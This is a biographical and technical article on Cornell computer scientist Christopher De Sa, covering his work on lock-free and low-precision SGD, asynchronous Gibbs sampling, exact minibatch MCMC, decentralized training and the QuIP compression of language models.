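# Christopher De Sa: career, research and public positions

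## Who is Christopher De Sa, and what has his career been?

Christopher De Sa is a computer scientist and associate professor at Cornell University, where he runs the Relax ML Lab. He studies how to make machine learning faster. An algorithm that tolerates small errors can skip slow steps that an exact one needs, such as keeping many processors in agreement or storing every number to many digits. Across his papers, he tries to determine how much error an algorithm can tolerate before its results become unreliable, usually with both proofs and experiments.

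De Sa has asked this question about model training, statistical sampling and the compression of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He and his former student A. Feder Cooper have also applied it to law and public policy, where the error may affect people other than the engineer.

### Two noisy algorithms and two shortcuts

His early work concerns two algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the usual method for training a model. A model holds a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them until the model's outputs fit the data. Working out the best direction of change exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset for every step. SGD instead picks one example (or a small batch) at random and corrects the weights from that alone:

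w ← w − α∇fᵢ(w)

w stands for the weights, fᵢ for the model's error on example i, ∇fᵢ for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α for the size of the step. A single correction may point the wrong way, but if every example is equally likely to be picked, the average correction is the one the full dataset would give, and the model improves over many steps.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a probability distribution, often one too large to write down, whereas SGD searches for one good set of weights. A thousand linked yes-or-no unknowns, for example, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. An MCMC program starts from one combination, repeatedly changes it at random according to a fixed rule, and counts how often each value turns up over a long run. Gibbs sampling, the variant that matters most in De Sa's early papers, redraws one variable at a time, given the current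 values of all the others.

Both algorithms are random by design, so they already tolerate some noise, which makes shortcuts possible. One shortcut is asynchronous execution. Modern processors run several threads of work at once, and programmers normally use locks to stop two threads from changing the same data at the same time. Asynchronous threads do not wait for one another, which can cause race conditions, errors that arise when one thread computes with a value that another has since changed. Suppose two threads both read a shared value of 10, one to add 1 and the other to add 2. The thread that writes last overwrites the other's result, so the value ends at 11 or 12 instead of 13.

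The other shortcut is low precision, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. A 32-bit number can take more than four billion values and an 8-bit number only 256, so the computer has to round. A shop does something similar if it rounds every price to the nearest ten cents, recording $3.47 as $3.50. Over a hundred sales of assorted goods, the errors mostly cancel because some prices are rounded up and others down, and the day's total is typically off by about 30 cents. If all hundred sales are of the same $3.47 item, every price is rounded up and the total is $3 too high.

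De Sa called his way of using such shortcuts "mindful relaxation". He explained it in UC San Diego's notice for *Relaxing Bottlenecks for Fast Machine Learning*, a talk he gave near the end of his doctorate, using asynchronous Gibbs sampling as the example. The researcher first finds a bottleneck and removes it by changing what the algorithm does. In this example, threads redraw variables without coordination, from values that may be out of date. The altered program is no longer textbook Gibbs sampling, so the textbook proofs no longer cover it. The researcher then looks for structure in the problem that makes a new proof possible, and uses knowledge of that structure to improve the speed and accuracy of the whole system.

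De Sa wants a proof even when a programmer has dropped the locks and the answers still look right. His reason is that the output of noisy algorithms is not necessarily accurate, so the people who use them cannot always be confident in the result.

### Stanford

That argument comes from his doctoral dissertation, *Fast stochastic algorithms for machine learning* (2017), which he submitted to the Department of Electrical Engineering at Stanford University. In part of it, De Sa develops two conditions, one for Gibbs sampling and one for SGD, under which each algorithm provably works on problems that had no such guarantee before.

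The rest of the dissertation is about speed. De Sa starts from Hogwild!, a 2011 method that runs SGD on many threads with no locks on the shared model, and proves that running without locks can speed up both SGD and Gibbs sampling in cases that earlier proofs had not covered. He then turns to low precision. Machine learning programs traditionally used 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, in which the point can move to suit very large or very small values. He replaces them with 8-bit or 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which take fewer resources to compute with, move and store. Buckwild! is his name for the combination of low precision with Hogwild!. The engineering part of the dissertation presents a new way to think about where precision enters an SGD program, along with software optimizations and hardware changes that would make Buckwild! run faster. His guarantees hold only in some cases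 and under some conditions, and much of the work goes into identifying them.

De Sa's primary advisor was Kunle Olukotun, who works on computer hardware. Christopher Ré, who works on machine learning, and Stephen Boyd, a specialist in convex optimization, also advised him. In the biography for his San Diego talk, De Sa mentioned only Ré and Olukotun, whose fields he combined in his own work.

Olukotun's expertise was in hardware. He is a pioneer of the multicore processor, a chip with several processing units working side by side, and he led Stanford's Hydra project to build one, according to his faculty profile, Stanford University's *Kunle Olukotun*. He also founded Afara Websystems, whose Niagara processor went to Sun Microsystems, and in 2017 he co-founded the AI company SambaNova Systems. In the 2000s he published many papers on transactional memory, a technique that lets threads work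 on shared data at the same time while the system detects conflicts and undoes the work that caused them. For statistical algorithms, De Sa instead let the conflicts stand and tried to prove that they did little harm.

Ré wrote the original Hogwild! paper with Feng Niu, Benjamin Recht and Stephen Wright, and De Sa set out to explain its algorithm. Ré works on both data systems and machine learning. On his Stanford University page, he writes that his lab's real goal is to help students become professors, entrepreneurs and researchers. He says more than a dozen members have started professorships, and De Sa is one of them.

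Four papers that De Sa and Olukotun published between 2015 and 2017 cover much of the same material as the dissertation, two on Gibbs sampling and two on SGD. *Taming the Wild*, from 2015, introduced Buckwild!. The paper on asynchronous Gibbs sampling, which De Sa wrote with Ré and Olukotun, won him his first major prize, a best paper award at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML's *Awards* (2016) lists two other best papers that year, both largely from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. *Ensuring Rapid Mixing and Low Bias for Asynchronous Gibbs Sampling* (De Sa, Olukotun and Ré, 2017) is a five-page version of the winning paper, presented the next year at IJCAI, another large AI conference, in a track for leading work from sister conferences.

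### Cornell

After Stanford, De Sa moved to Cornell's computer science department, where he took on Yucheng Lu as one of his doctoral students. In June 2020 the two released *Optimal Complexity in Decentralized Training*, a study of training spread over many machines with no central coordinator. ICML gave the paper an Outstanding Paper Honorable Mention in 2021.

He was promoted to associate professor with tenure. Hazy Research (2024), Ré's lab at Stanford, reported the promotion as recent in a December 2024 round-up of news about former members. AI Institutes, the directory of a group of American AI research institutes, lists him at the same rank in an undated entry. Neither source indicates a later promotion or move, but they are stronger evidence of his position around the end of 2024 than in late 2026.

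The directory entry also suggests that his interests have been steady. It describes his expertise in almost the same words as the biography he used as a doctoral student: algorithmic, software and hardware techniques for fast machine learning, with a focus on "relaxed-consistency" versions of stochastic algorithms. Relaxed consistency means that different parts of a system may temporarily work from different versions of the same data. The entry adds low-precision SGD and MCMC to the examples.

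De Sa is also a faculty researcher in AI-LEAF, an institute that applies AI to farming, forestry and climate. He belongs to two of its project groups. One works on choosing climate-mitigation practices that must meet several criteria at once, and the other works on payments for greenhouse-gas and ecosystem services.

Hazy Research, his former lab, selected eleven of his papers from 2019 to 2024. The lab is not a neutral judge, but its selection gives a fair idea of the range of his work. Three papers are about sampling, two are about communication among machines that train a model together, and two are about the choice and order of training examples. One, QuIP (2023), is about compressing language models. Another returns to the problem of rounding by examining the numerical accuracy of hyperbolic embeddings, which place tree-like data such as a taxonomy in a curved space. The remaining two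 are from his work with Cooper on fairness and regulation.

In his papers on training examples, De Sa questions the usual assumption that SGD draws each example at random, independently of the ones before. In practice, many programs shuffle the dataset and run through it once before shuffling again, a method called random reshuffling. De Sa published *Random Reshuffling is Not Always Better* in 2020, and by 2022 he had moved on to a general analysis of how the selection of examples affects SGD. If the order matters, a program might train faster by choosing it well.

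Google supported this line of work through its Research Scholar program. *Announcing the 2021 Research Scholar Program Recipients* (Saei, 2021) describes the program, which made 77 awards in its first year, as a way to develop collaborations with new professors. Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients* lists De Sa's project, "Example Selection for Large-Scale Optimization and Learning", among the machine learning awards. Hazy Research dates the award to 2021, but Google's own list is more reliable and places it in 2023, since the list runs backward from 2025 in yearly groups and his name is in the third.

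De Sa was program chair of MLSys in 2024, according to Hazy Research. A program chair oversees the selection of papers for the conference, which fits his work because it covers machine learning and the computer systems that run it. Consistent with Hazy Research's account, Gibbons, Pekhimenko and De Sa (2024) edited the *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Conference on Machine Learning and Systems*, from the meeting in Santa Clara, California, that May.

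He also advises Together AI, which runs AI models for customers and so has a direct interest in making them cheaper to run. Its chief technology officer, Ce Zhang, and chief scientist, Tri Dao, are also former members of Ré's lab.

### Doctoral students

Several people De Sa trained now have research careers or are working toward them. Ruqi Zhang, who worked with him on sampling methods, joined the faculty at Purdue University. Cooper, whose research covers machine learning and law, took a faculty post at Yale. Hazy Research names both as his students.

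Lu came to Cornell with a degree in electronic engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Facebook Research's *Yucheng Lu*, his profile as a 2022 fellow of Meta's research program, lists De Sa as his advisor. It describes his goal as machine learning systems that are both scalable and provably correct, which could also describe De Sa's goal. Lu's projects covered decentralized training, the ordering of training samples, and the compression of both models and the messages machines exchange during training.

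Albert Tseng, who was in the second year of his doctorate around 2024, works on efficient machine learning with De Sa as his advisor. Before his doctorate, he studied at Caltech and then worked as a machine learning engineer at Nuro, on autonomous vehicles for last-mile delivery. He and Jerry Chee were joint first authors of QuIP#, a 2024 successor to QuIP, and De Sa was the last author. Tseng also worked with De Sa, Tao Yu and Toni Liu on *Shadow Cones*, a paper about representing partial orders. For example, spaniels and poodles are both kinds of dog, and dogs are a kind of animal, but neither breed is a kind of the other.

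## Why can model training tolerate race conditions and rounding errors?

SGD works despite the noise from random sampling, and it can also tolerate some extra error, provided the error is small and does not keep pushing the weights in the same wrong direction. De Sa's early work on SGD formalizes this intuition.

### Hogwild! and sparse updates

*HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) removed the locks on the shared weights. Each thread applies its correction one weight at a time, and each addition is atomic, meaning that no other thread can interrupt it. If two threads add 1 and 2 to a weight of 10, the result is therefore 13. The remaining problem is staleness, which means that a thread may compute its correction from out-of-date weights.

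Staleness does little harm if updates are sparse, which means that each example involves only a few of the weights. Film ratings are a good case. One rating concerns one viewer and one film, so two threads working on different ratings rarely touch the same weights. Niu and colleagues measured this with ρ, the largest share of examples that overlap with any one example, which was 0.25% for a dataset of Netflix ratings. The number of steps in their guarantee grows in proportion to

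1 + 6ρτ + 6τ²Ω√Δ

Here τ is the longest delay in updates, Ω is the largest number of weights that any example uses, and Δ is the largest share of examples that use any one weight. With no delay, the expression equals 1 and the guarantee is the same as for ordinary SGD.

On the Netflix data, using ten cores, Hogwild! took 301 seconds to reach the same training error that a rival scheme, in which threads update in turn, reached in 2,569 seconds. RCV1, a collection of news stories, looked like a bad case for Hogwild! because ρ was 0.44 and at least one weight appeared in every example. Hogwild! still ran about three times as fast as a single thread, so the theory was too pessimistic and a better proof was possible.

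### A score that does not rise on average

In *Taming the Wild* (2015), De Sa, Zhang and colleagues wanted a single proof technique for delays, rounding and other errors, so that each new shortcut would not need its own analysis. They define the success region as all weights whose squared distance from the best weights, x*, is at most ε. A run succeeds if it enters this region at any point in its first T steps, and F_T is the event that it fails to.

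They then give each state of the run a score, W, which represents "how unhappy we are with the current state". The technical name is a rate supermartingale, and it has two main properties:

- One more step of ordinary SGD does not raise the score on average, whatever the current state.
- If the run has not succeeded after T steps, the score is at least T.

For SGD on a simple bowl-shaped problem, the score is a scaled logarithm of the squared distance from x*, plus the number of steps taken. The step count rises by one each time, so the distance term has to fall by at least one on average.

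A bound on failure follows quickly. The average score after T steps cannot exceed the average starting score, E[W₀]. Every failed run has a score of at least T, and no run has a negative score, so the probability of failure times T cannot exceed E[W₀] either:

P(F_T) ≤ E[W₀] / T

If the score starts at 1,000, for example, the chance of failure after 10,000 steps is at most 10%.

With several threads, W may rise on average, because each thread computes its update from old weights. De Sa and colleagues limit the damage with four quantities:

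- τ is the worst-case expected delay, roughly the number of recent updates that a thread's copy of the weights may lack.
- ξ is an upper limit on the average size of one update.
- R limits how much an update changes, on average, for each unit of distance between the old weights and the current ones.
- H limits how much the score changes for each unit that the weights move.

A thread that lacks τ updates of size ξ works from weights about ξτ away from the current ones. This changes its own update by at most about Rξτ, and so changes the score by at most about HRξτ. Over T steps the score can therefore creep up by HRξτT. A failed run still has a score of at least T, but delay may now account for part of it, and only the remaining (1 − HRξτ)T counts in the bound:

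P(F_T) ≤ E[W₀] / ((1 − HRξτ)T)

The formula holds when HRξτ is below 1. At 1 or above, the theorem gives no guarantee. If HRξτ is 0.1, the 10% in the example becomes about 11.1%. Delay weakens the guarantee only by a constant factor because each late update can add only a limited amount to the score, however long the run.

The full proof uses a second score, V. It subtracts the allowance HRξτ for every step and adds a penalty when recent updates have moved the weights far, since old copies are then less accurate. V does not rise on average even with delays, so the one-thread argument still applies.

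### What races and rounding cost in steps

To apply the theorem to SGD, De Sa and colleagues assume that the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl, at a rate of at least c everywhere. They also assume that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L as the weights move, and that its average squared size is at most M². The rounding error in each update is assumed to be at most καM, where κ is a rounding factor and α is the step size.

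For a given chance of failure, the number of steps in the guarantee is proportional to the expressions below. The values use L = 1, M = 10, an expected delay of 12 and √ε = 0.1, with κ = 0.1 in the last row. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Program | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One thread, full precision | M² | 100 |
| Many threads without locks | M² + 2LMτ√ε | 124 |
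| Many threads without locks, with rounding | M²(1 + κ²) + LMτ(2 + κ²)√ε | about 125.1 |

Races add 24% to the number of steps, but twelve threads could ideally run those steps twelve times as fast, so the program would finish in just over a tenth of the time. Rounding adds less than 1% more because the formula uses only the square of κ. These figures assume that the programmer reduces the step size in the same proportion as the number of steps grows.

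### A problem with false solutions

Many machine learning problems are non-convex. Unlike a bowl, which has a single lowest point, they have other places where training can get stuck. De Sa, Olukotun and Ré studied one family of these problems in *Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Some Non-convex Matrix Problems* (2014). One example is matrix completion, in which a program fills in a large table from a few known entries, assuming that a small number of patterns explain the whole table.

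Ordinary SGD diverges on this problem from some starting points. Their algorithm, Alecton, adjusts the step to the size of the current solution, so each step becomes a multiplication by a random sample of the matrix. It can still stall at a wrong answer if it starts in exactly the wrong place, so they prove only that a random start succeeds with constant probability. For an n × n matrix with a fixed number of patterns, this takes on the order of (n log n)/ε steps.

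The supermartingale method suits such problems because it bounds the chance that a run fails instead of requiring every run to succeed. *Taming the Wild* extends the Alecton result to threads running without locks, for the one-pattern case and assuming also that the solution stays within a bounded range. The guarantee covers this one kind of non-convex problem, not neural networks in general. In a test on an artificial matrix, twelve threads took 1.39 seconds, compared with 6.86 for one thread, and both settled at the same level of error.

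### Buckwild! in practice

De Sa and colleagues tested Buckwild! on logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. On the RCV1 dataset, the training loss was 0.1888 with 32-bit numbers and 0.1879 with 8-bit numbers. On the three other datasets, the losses differed by at most 0.0016, and neither precision consistently gave the lower loss.

On a version of RCV1 that stores every entry, including the zeros, Buckwild! ran up to 2.3 times as fast as the best Hogwild! program. Extra threads stopped helping once the processor was reading from memory as fast as it could. Four-bit arithmetic was slower than 8-bit because the processor had no instructions for it, and 1-bit numbers lost too much information to give good results.

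The 2015 experiments left open which numbers a programmer should round. De Sa, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Optimizing Asynchronous Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Descent*, answered with the DMGC model, named after four kinds of number:

- **Dataset** numbers are the training examples. They do not change, so the program rounds them only once.
- **Model** numbers are the weights. The program has to round them again at every update.
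- **Gradient** numbers are the intermediate values in computing a correction.
- **Communication** numbers are the values that threads send one another. Hogwild! has none of its own, because its threads communicate through the shared weights.

A program with 8-bit data and 16-bit weights, for example, is labeled D8M16. The label is useful because it is unclear from "8-bit training" alone which numbers have 8 bits.

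Rounding a model's numbers to the nearest value can repeat the same error at every update, just as a shop that sells only $3.47 items would record $3.50 every time if it rounded to the nearest ten cents. Unbiased rounding would randomly record $3.50 for 70% of sales and $3.40 for the rest, which keeps the average at $3.47. This method usually produces more accurate models, but generating the random numbers takes time. De Sa and colleagues used a very fast generator and shared its output among many weights, which in some cases made unbiased rounding as fast as rounding to the nearest value.

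Their hand-written processor instructions made Buckwild! up to 11 times as fast as the code a standard compiler produced for the same low-precision algorithm, so this figure does not measure the benefit of low precision itself. The average speedup was 9.7 times on dense data with 8-bit numbers, but only 1.4 times on sparse data. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, 8-bit training ran 5.9 times as fast as 32-bit training, with results within a percent of the 32-bit results.

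They also proposed a change to the processor. Each core keeps a copy of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a weight, the hardware sends the other cores a message to discard their old copies, and they have to wait for new ones. The proposed "obstinate cache" ignores a random share of these messages, for the weights only. Cores therefore use outdated weights more often, which the 2015 theory suggests SGD can tolerate. In simulations of an 18-core processor, ignoring about half of the messages removed the slowdown that small models otherwise suffer, and ignoring 95% had no detectable effect on accuracy.

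### How realistic are the assumptions?

The 2015 proof does not need the sparsity measures of Niu and colleagues, but it makes the strong assumption that each write changes only one weight. In a neural network, a single example can change nearly all the weights. The 2011 proof has a similar gap, because it covers a version that updates one randomly chosen weight per example, while the program in the experiments updated every weight the example involved.

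Mania, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Perturbed Iterate Analysis for Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization*, offered a rival proof for the full update. Recht, one of the inventors of Hogwild!, was among them. They treat each step as ordinary SGD with slightly wrong input:

x_{j+1} = x_j − γg(x_j + n_j)

In this formula, γ is the step size, g is the gradient on a random example, and n_j is the difference between the weights the thread read and an idealized, up-to-date set. If n_j is small enough, the expected distance from the solution shrinks almost as fast as it does with one thread. The proof also holds if weights change while a thread is reading them.

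Mania and colleagues found a subtler flaw in the 2011 proof, which numbers the examples in the order threads finish them. Threads finish examples with few weights sooner, so the early ones are not the fair random sample that the theory of SGD requires. Numbering the examples in the order threads pick them solves this. Their analysis of Hogwild! is more realistic than De Sa's, although it still relies on conflicts between examples being rare. De Sa's method also covers rounding and the matrix problem.

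De Sa later helped to remove the one-weight assumption. In *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (2018), Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov called the assumption "non-standard" and proved a result without it, but the new bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the table's inputs of twelve threads, a longest delay of 12 and 10,000 weights, the penalty for delay is 4,800 units, compared with 24 before. The comparison is rough because the two papers define L slightly differently, but the guarantee is clearly much weaker for dense updates. Alistarh and colleagues suggest that training does better in practice because gradients are often sparse, programmers can choose small steps, and real delays are not arranged to do the most harm.

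They also worked out how much harm the worst delays could do. Suppose two threads are minimizing x²/2, whose lowest point is at x = 0. Both compute a correction at x = 1, with a step size of 0.1. The first thread then takes 50 steps and brings x down to about 0.005. When the second thread adds its old correction, x jumps to about −0.095, roughly 18 times as far from the solution. With a fixed step size, such delays can slow training in proportion to their length.

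The example also shows a weakness in the 2015 definition of success, which counts a run as successful once it enters the success region, even if a stale update later pushes it out. The 2018 remedy is to train in rounds, halve the step size after each one, and never apply an update left over from an earlier round.

Another criticism is that assuming a limit M on the size of the gradients contradicts strong convexity, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) point out in *SGD and Hogwild! Convergence Without the Bounded Gradients Assumption*. A strongly convex function is shaped like a bowl whose sides get steeper without limit, so no M can hold everywhere. They name *Taming the Wild* among the works that rely on this assumption. A program can remove the contradiction by keeping the weights within a fixed range, so the 2015 argument can be repaired. Even then, programmers need M to choose the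 step size, and they usually do not know it.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the gradient for each example changes smoothly and shrinking the step size over time. Delay then does not affect the main term of their error bound, even if the delay grows slowly during training. They tested delays of up to 100 steps on two datasets and found little effect, though they simulated the delays on a single core.

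The Buckwild! proof covers only unbiased rounding, so it does not apply to a program that always rounds to the nearest value. The rounding error the proof allows also shrinks with the step size, so a programmer who takes smaller steps to get a more accurate model needs more precise numbers too.

### What large-scale training has kept

Large language models are now trained using low-precision arithmetic. *Taming the Wild* reported no useful speedup at 4 bits, but chips now support 4-bit arithmetic directly. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, mostly in a 4-bit format. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version. The training method uses stochastic rounding, another name for unbiased rounding, and keeps some layers at higher precision.

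In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared training recipes on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. Their recommended recipe keeps gradients unbiased, with less error than stochastic rounding. Dan Alistarh, De Sa's co-author in 2018, was on the team. This supports De Sa's early interest in low precision and unbiased errors but does not show that his work led to the current methods. Other researchers had used unbiased rounding before him, as he acknowledged in 2017.

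The evidence for lock-free updates is much weaker. Hogwild! suits threads that share one memory, whereas large models train across many processors that exchange messages. Researchers still study delay in that setting, but the delay is more predictable. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) deals with updates that arrive one step late on a schedule, rather than with racing threads.

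The benefit of asynchrony is also in dispute. *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026) argues that synchronous methods, in which processors wait for one another, are already close to optimal. In one of its tests, four processors trained a small language model about equally fast either way. This test is too small to settle the question for large models, and the theory is also unfinished. According to *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026), even the simplest asynchronous arrangement, in which every processor has a full copy of the model, "remains poorly understood".

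## How did he extend this approach to sampling, distributed training and language models?

Errors do more lasting damage in sampling than in training. In SGD, later updates can correct an early error, but an MCMC program has to visit every combination of values with the right frequency, and a small recurring error permanently shifts those frequencies.

### Gibbs sampling without locks

In their prize-winning 2016 paper, De Sa and colleagues illustrated the problem using two variables that can each be 0 or 1. The combinations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/3, and (0, 0) is impossible. Suppose the program is at (1, 1) and two threads each redraw a different variable at the same moment. Each thread reads the other variable as 1, so it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both pick 0 a quarter of the time, producing the impossible (0, 0). In a test with two threads, (0, 0)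 made up almost 5% of a million samples, a bias that more samples would not have removed.

For each variable taken alone, the frequencies were off by only 0.4 percentage points. Many users need only the probabilities of events that involve a few variables, so De Sa and colleagues measured bias by the largest error in any such probability.

Their guarantees depend on the total influence, α. For each variable, they add up the most that every other variable could shift its probabilities, and α is the largest of these totals. If α is below 1, a requirement known as Dobrushin's condition, the effect of the starting point falls below ε within

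(n + ατ*)/(1 − α) × log(n/ε)

steps. Here n is the number of variables and τ* measures the delay between threads. The formula for ordinary Gibbs sampling is the same without ατ*. With 1,000 variables, α = 0.6 and τ* = 12, going without locks adds only 0.7% to the number of steps. The bias is also small in large models, because harmful races occur only about once in every n steps.

Without Dobrushin's condition, lock-free sampling can need far more steps than ordinary Gibbs sampling. De Sa and colleagues built a model in which one group of variables keeps producing races and a second group gets stuck when they occur. Ordinary Gibbs sampling settles in about N log N steps, where N is the size of each group, but the number the lock-free version needs can grow exponentially with N. They had to design this model specially, and simpler, practical models did not seem to behave this way. On an 11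 GB dataset of facts extracted from text, lock-free sampling ran up to 2.8 times as fast as a single thread.

### Exact samples from part of the data

De Sa later worked on a shortcut that adds no bias. Metropolis-Hastings, another MCMC method, proposes a random change and accepts or rejects it by comparing the probabilities of the new and old states. This comparison normally needs a sum over the whole dataset. Many faster methods estimate the sum from a minibatch, a small random part of the data, which introduces a slight error into each decision.

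Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Exact Minibatch Metropolis-Hastings*, proved that this tolerance is risky. For any inexact method of the general type they studied, there is a problem on which the final distribution is almost completely wrong, even if each decision is nearly right. In their example, a random walk along a line, a slight preference for one direction barely affects any single step, but over a long run it piles the samples up at one end.

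Their own method, TunaMH, requires a known limit on how much each data point can affect the comparison. At every step it works as follows:

1. The program proposes a change and draws a random batch size, which tends to be larger for bigger changes.
2. It picks that many data points, favoring those with higher limits, and randomly discards some of them.
3. It accepts or rejects the change using only the points that remain.

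The discarding rule keeps the method exact. It makes the chance of drawing a particular minibatch differ between a move and its reverse, and this difference cancels the sum over the full dataset, leaving only terms for the points in the minibatch. Probability then flows equally in both directions between any two states, so the target distribution does not change.

TunaMH's average batch size is χC²M² + CM, where C is the sum of the limits and M reflects the size of the proposed change. The user chooses χ. A larger value brings the convergence rate closer to that of the full-data method, and a value of about 11.5 guarantees at least half that rate. Zhang and colleagues also proved that any exact method of this type with such a guarantee needs batches of at least some constant times C²M² + CM. TunaMH is therefore within a constant factor of optimal among methods that use no extra assumptions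 and carry no information from one step to the next.

On an artificial problem with a million data points, TunaMH used an average of 86 points per step, compared with 812 and 3,970 for two earlier exact methods. Cooper acknowledges in the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) that the theoretical advantage is hard to obtain in practice because TunaMH's batch size changes, whereas a program with a fixed batch size can reserve its memory in advance.

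### Training over a network

In decentralized training, each machine, or worker, has its own data and its own copy of the model, and exchanges messages only with its neighbors in a network. Lu and De Sa worked out how fast any method of this kind could be on non-convex problems. For the hardest problems, the number of iterations must grow at least in proportion to

ΔLσ²/(nBε⁴) + ΔLD/ε²

The first term comes from noise in the gradients. Here σ² is the variance of that noise, n is the number of workers, B is the number of gradients each worker computes per iteration, and ε is how small the gradient must be at the end. The second term comes from communication, and D is the number of links between the two workers farthest apart. Both terms also depend on Δ, how far the loss starts above its minimum, and L, how quickly the gradient can change. Doubling the number of workers halves the first term,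 but in a ring it also doubles D, so the communication term eventually becomes the larger one.

Lu and De Sa then showed that the bound is achievable up to a constant factor with DeFacto, an algorithm that alternates between computing gradients and averaging the models exactly. It performed badly in practice, partly because workers cannot compute while they communicate.

Their practical algorithm, DeTAG, uses gossip, in which workers repeatedly average their models with their neighbors'. The lower bound for gossip replaces D with 1/√(1 − λ), where λ is close to 1 if information spreads slowly through the network. DeTAG matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor by combining two existing techniques, one that speeds up the averaging and one that tracks how gradients differ between workers.

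They tested DeTAG on image classification with eight workers in a ring. When they shuffled the images fully, the methods they compared trained at similar speeds. When they sorted the images by class, so that each worker had only a few of the classes, the standard gossip method did not converge and DeTAG trained fastest.

An extended version, *Decentralized Learning*, adds momentum, which smooths SGD's steps, and includes tests on the larger ImageNet dataset. The original theory assumes that the noise has finite variance. *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives a near-optimal method for noise whose extreme values can make its variance infinite.

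### Rounding a finished language model

Buckwild! rounds numbers during training, so later updates can make up for some of the error. Post-training quantization rounds a model's weights after training has ended, when no further updates can compensate. It is used to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight but only 17.5 GB at two bits, though each two-bit weight can take only four values.

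Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, with De Sa as the last author, round one layer at a time. If W is the layer's original weight matrix and Ŵ the rounded one, they try to minimize the proxy loss

tr((Ŵ − W)H(Ŵ − W)ᵀ)

This is the average squared change in the layer's output. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H describes how large the layer's inputs are and how they vary together. Chee and colleagues estimated it from 128 passages of ordinary web text.

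Take a layer with two weights, W = (0.4, 0.4), and an H with ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The 0.9 means that the two inputs usually rise and fall together. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives (0, 0). Both errors are −0.4, so the loss is

0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.608

QuIP instead rounds one column at a time and feeds the error forward. It rounds the first weight to 0, which leaves it 0.4 too low. Before rounding the second weight, it adds 0.9 × 0.4, which gives 0.76 and rounds to 1. The errors are now −0.4 and 0.6, and the loss is

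0.16 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.088

The second weight is now further from its original value, but the layer's output is closer to its original value. The inputs move together, so the output depends mainly on the sum of the weights. That sum was 0.8, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

In a layer with many columns, QuIP takes the feedback coefficients from a factorization of H called the LDL decomposition, so the rounding method is called LDLQ. Chee and colleagues proved that LDLQ has the lowest average and worst-case loss of any method whose linear feedback depends on H but not on the weights. For the H in the example and weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.099 with feedback and 0.167 without.

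The proof applies when weights can be rounded to any whole number, but a two-bit weight has only four possible values. Chee and colleagues constructed a case in which this restriction makes LDLQ worse than nearest rounding. They also designed a version with a guarantee for limited ranges, but did not use it in practice because it needs much more computation and the problem rarely arises.

LDLQ is equivalent to GPTQ (also known as OPTQ), an existing method, but takes less computation. QuIP's main practical advance was therefore what it does before rounding.

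### Spreading out large values

A single large weight makes rounding harder because the few available values have to cover a wider range. QuIP therefore multiplies W on both sides by random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The available values then have to reach only 4 instead of 8, so they can be twice as close together.

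QuIP transforms H to match, which leaves the proxy loss of any given error unchanged, and reverses the rotation after rounding. The rotation is meant to make the weight matrix and H incoherent. A weight matrix is incoherent if no entry is much larger than the typical entry, and H is incoherent if the directions in which errors matter most are spread over many weights. Feedback is useless if errors in different weights have unrelated effects, because one error cannot then offset another. Chee and colleagues proved that, without incoherence, LDLQ can be no better than ordinary rounding.

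A full random rotation would be too slow to apply each time the model runs, so QuIP builds its rotation from two smaller ones. Rotating a list of 4,096 numbers then takes about 520,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

The benefit was greatest at two bits. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

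| Bits per weight | GPTQ | QuIP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 3.319 | 3.319 |
| 4 | 3.596 | 3.531 |
| 3 | 4.907 | 3.853 |
| 2 | 123.908 | 6.326 |

In 2023, this made QuIP the first post-training method to give usable language models at two bits per weight, although the loss of quality was still clear. Most of the improvement came from the processing before rounding, which rotates and rescales the weights and sets the range of available values differently. With two-bit nearest rounding, OPT-30B had a perplexity of 41,548. The full processing reduced it to 12.04, and adding feedback reduced it to 11.48, compared with 9.56 for the original model. The extra work slowed text generation to 81 milliseconds per token, compared with 53 for GPTQ.

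### QuIP# and QTIP

Two successors in 2024 kept LDLQ and improved the other parts. QuIP# replaced the random rotations with a randomized Hadamard transform, which flips the signs of randomly chosen numbers and then combines all the numbers in a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions. It also rounds weights in groups of eight to patterns from a shared list, which wastes fewer bits than rounding each weight alone. QTIP extends this to much longer groups with a trellis, a structure in which each choice limits the next ones.

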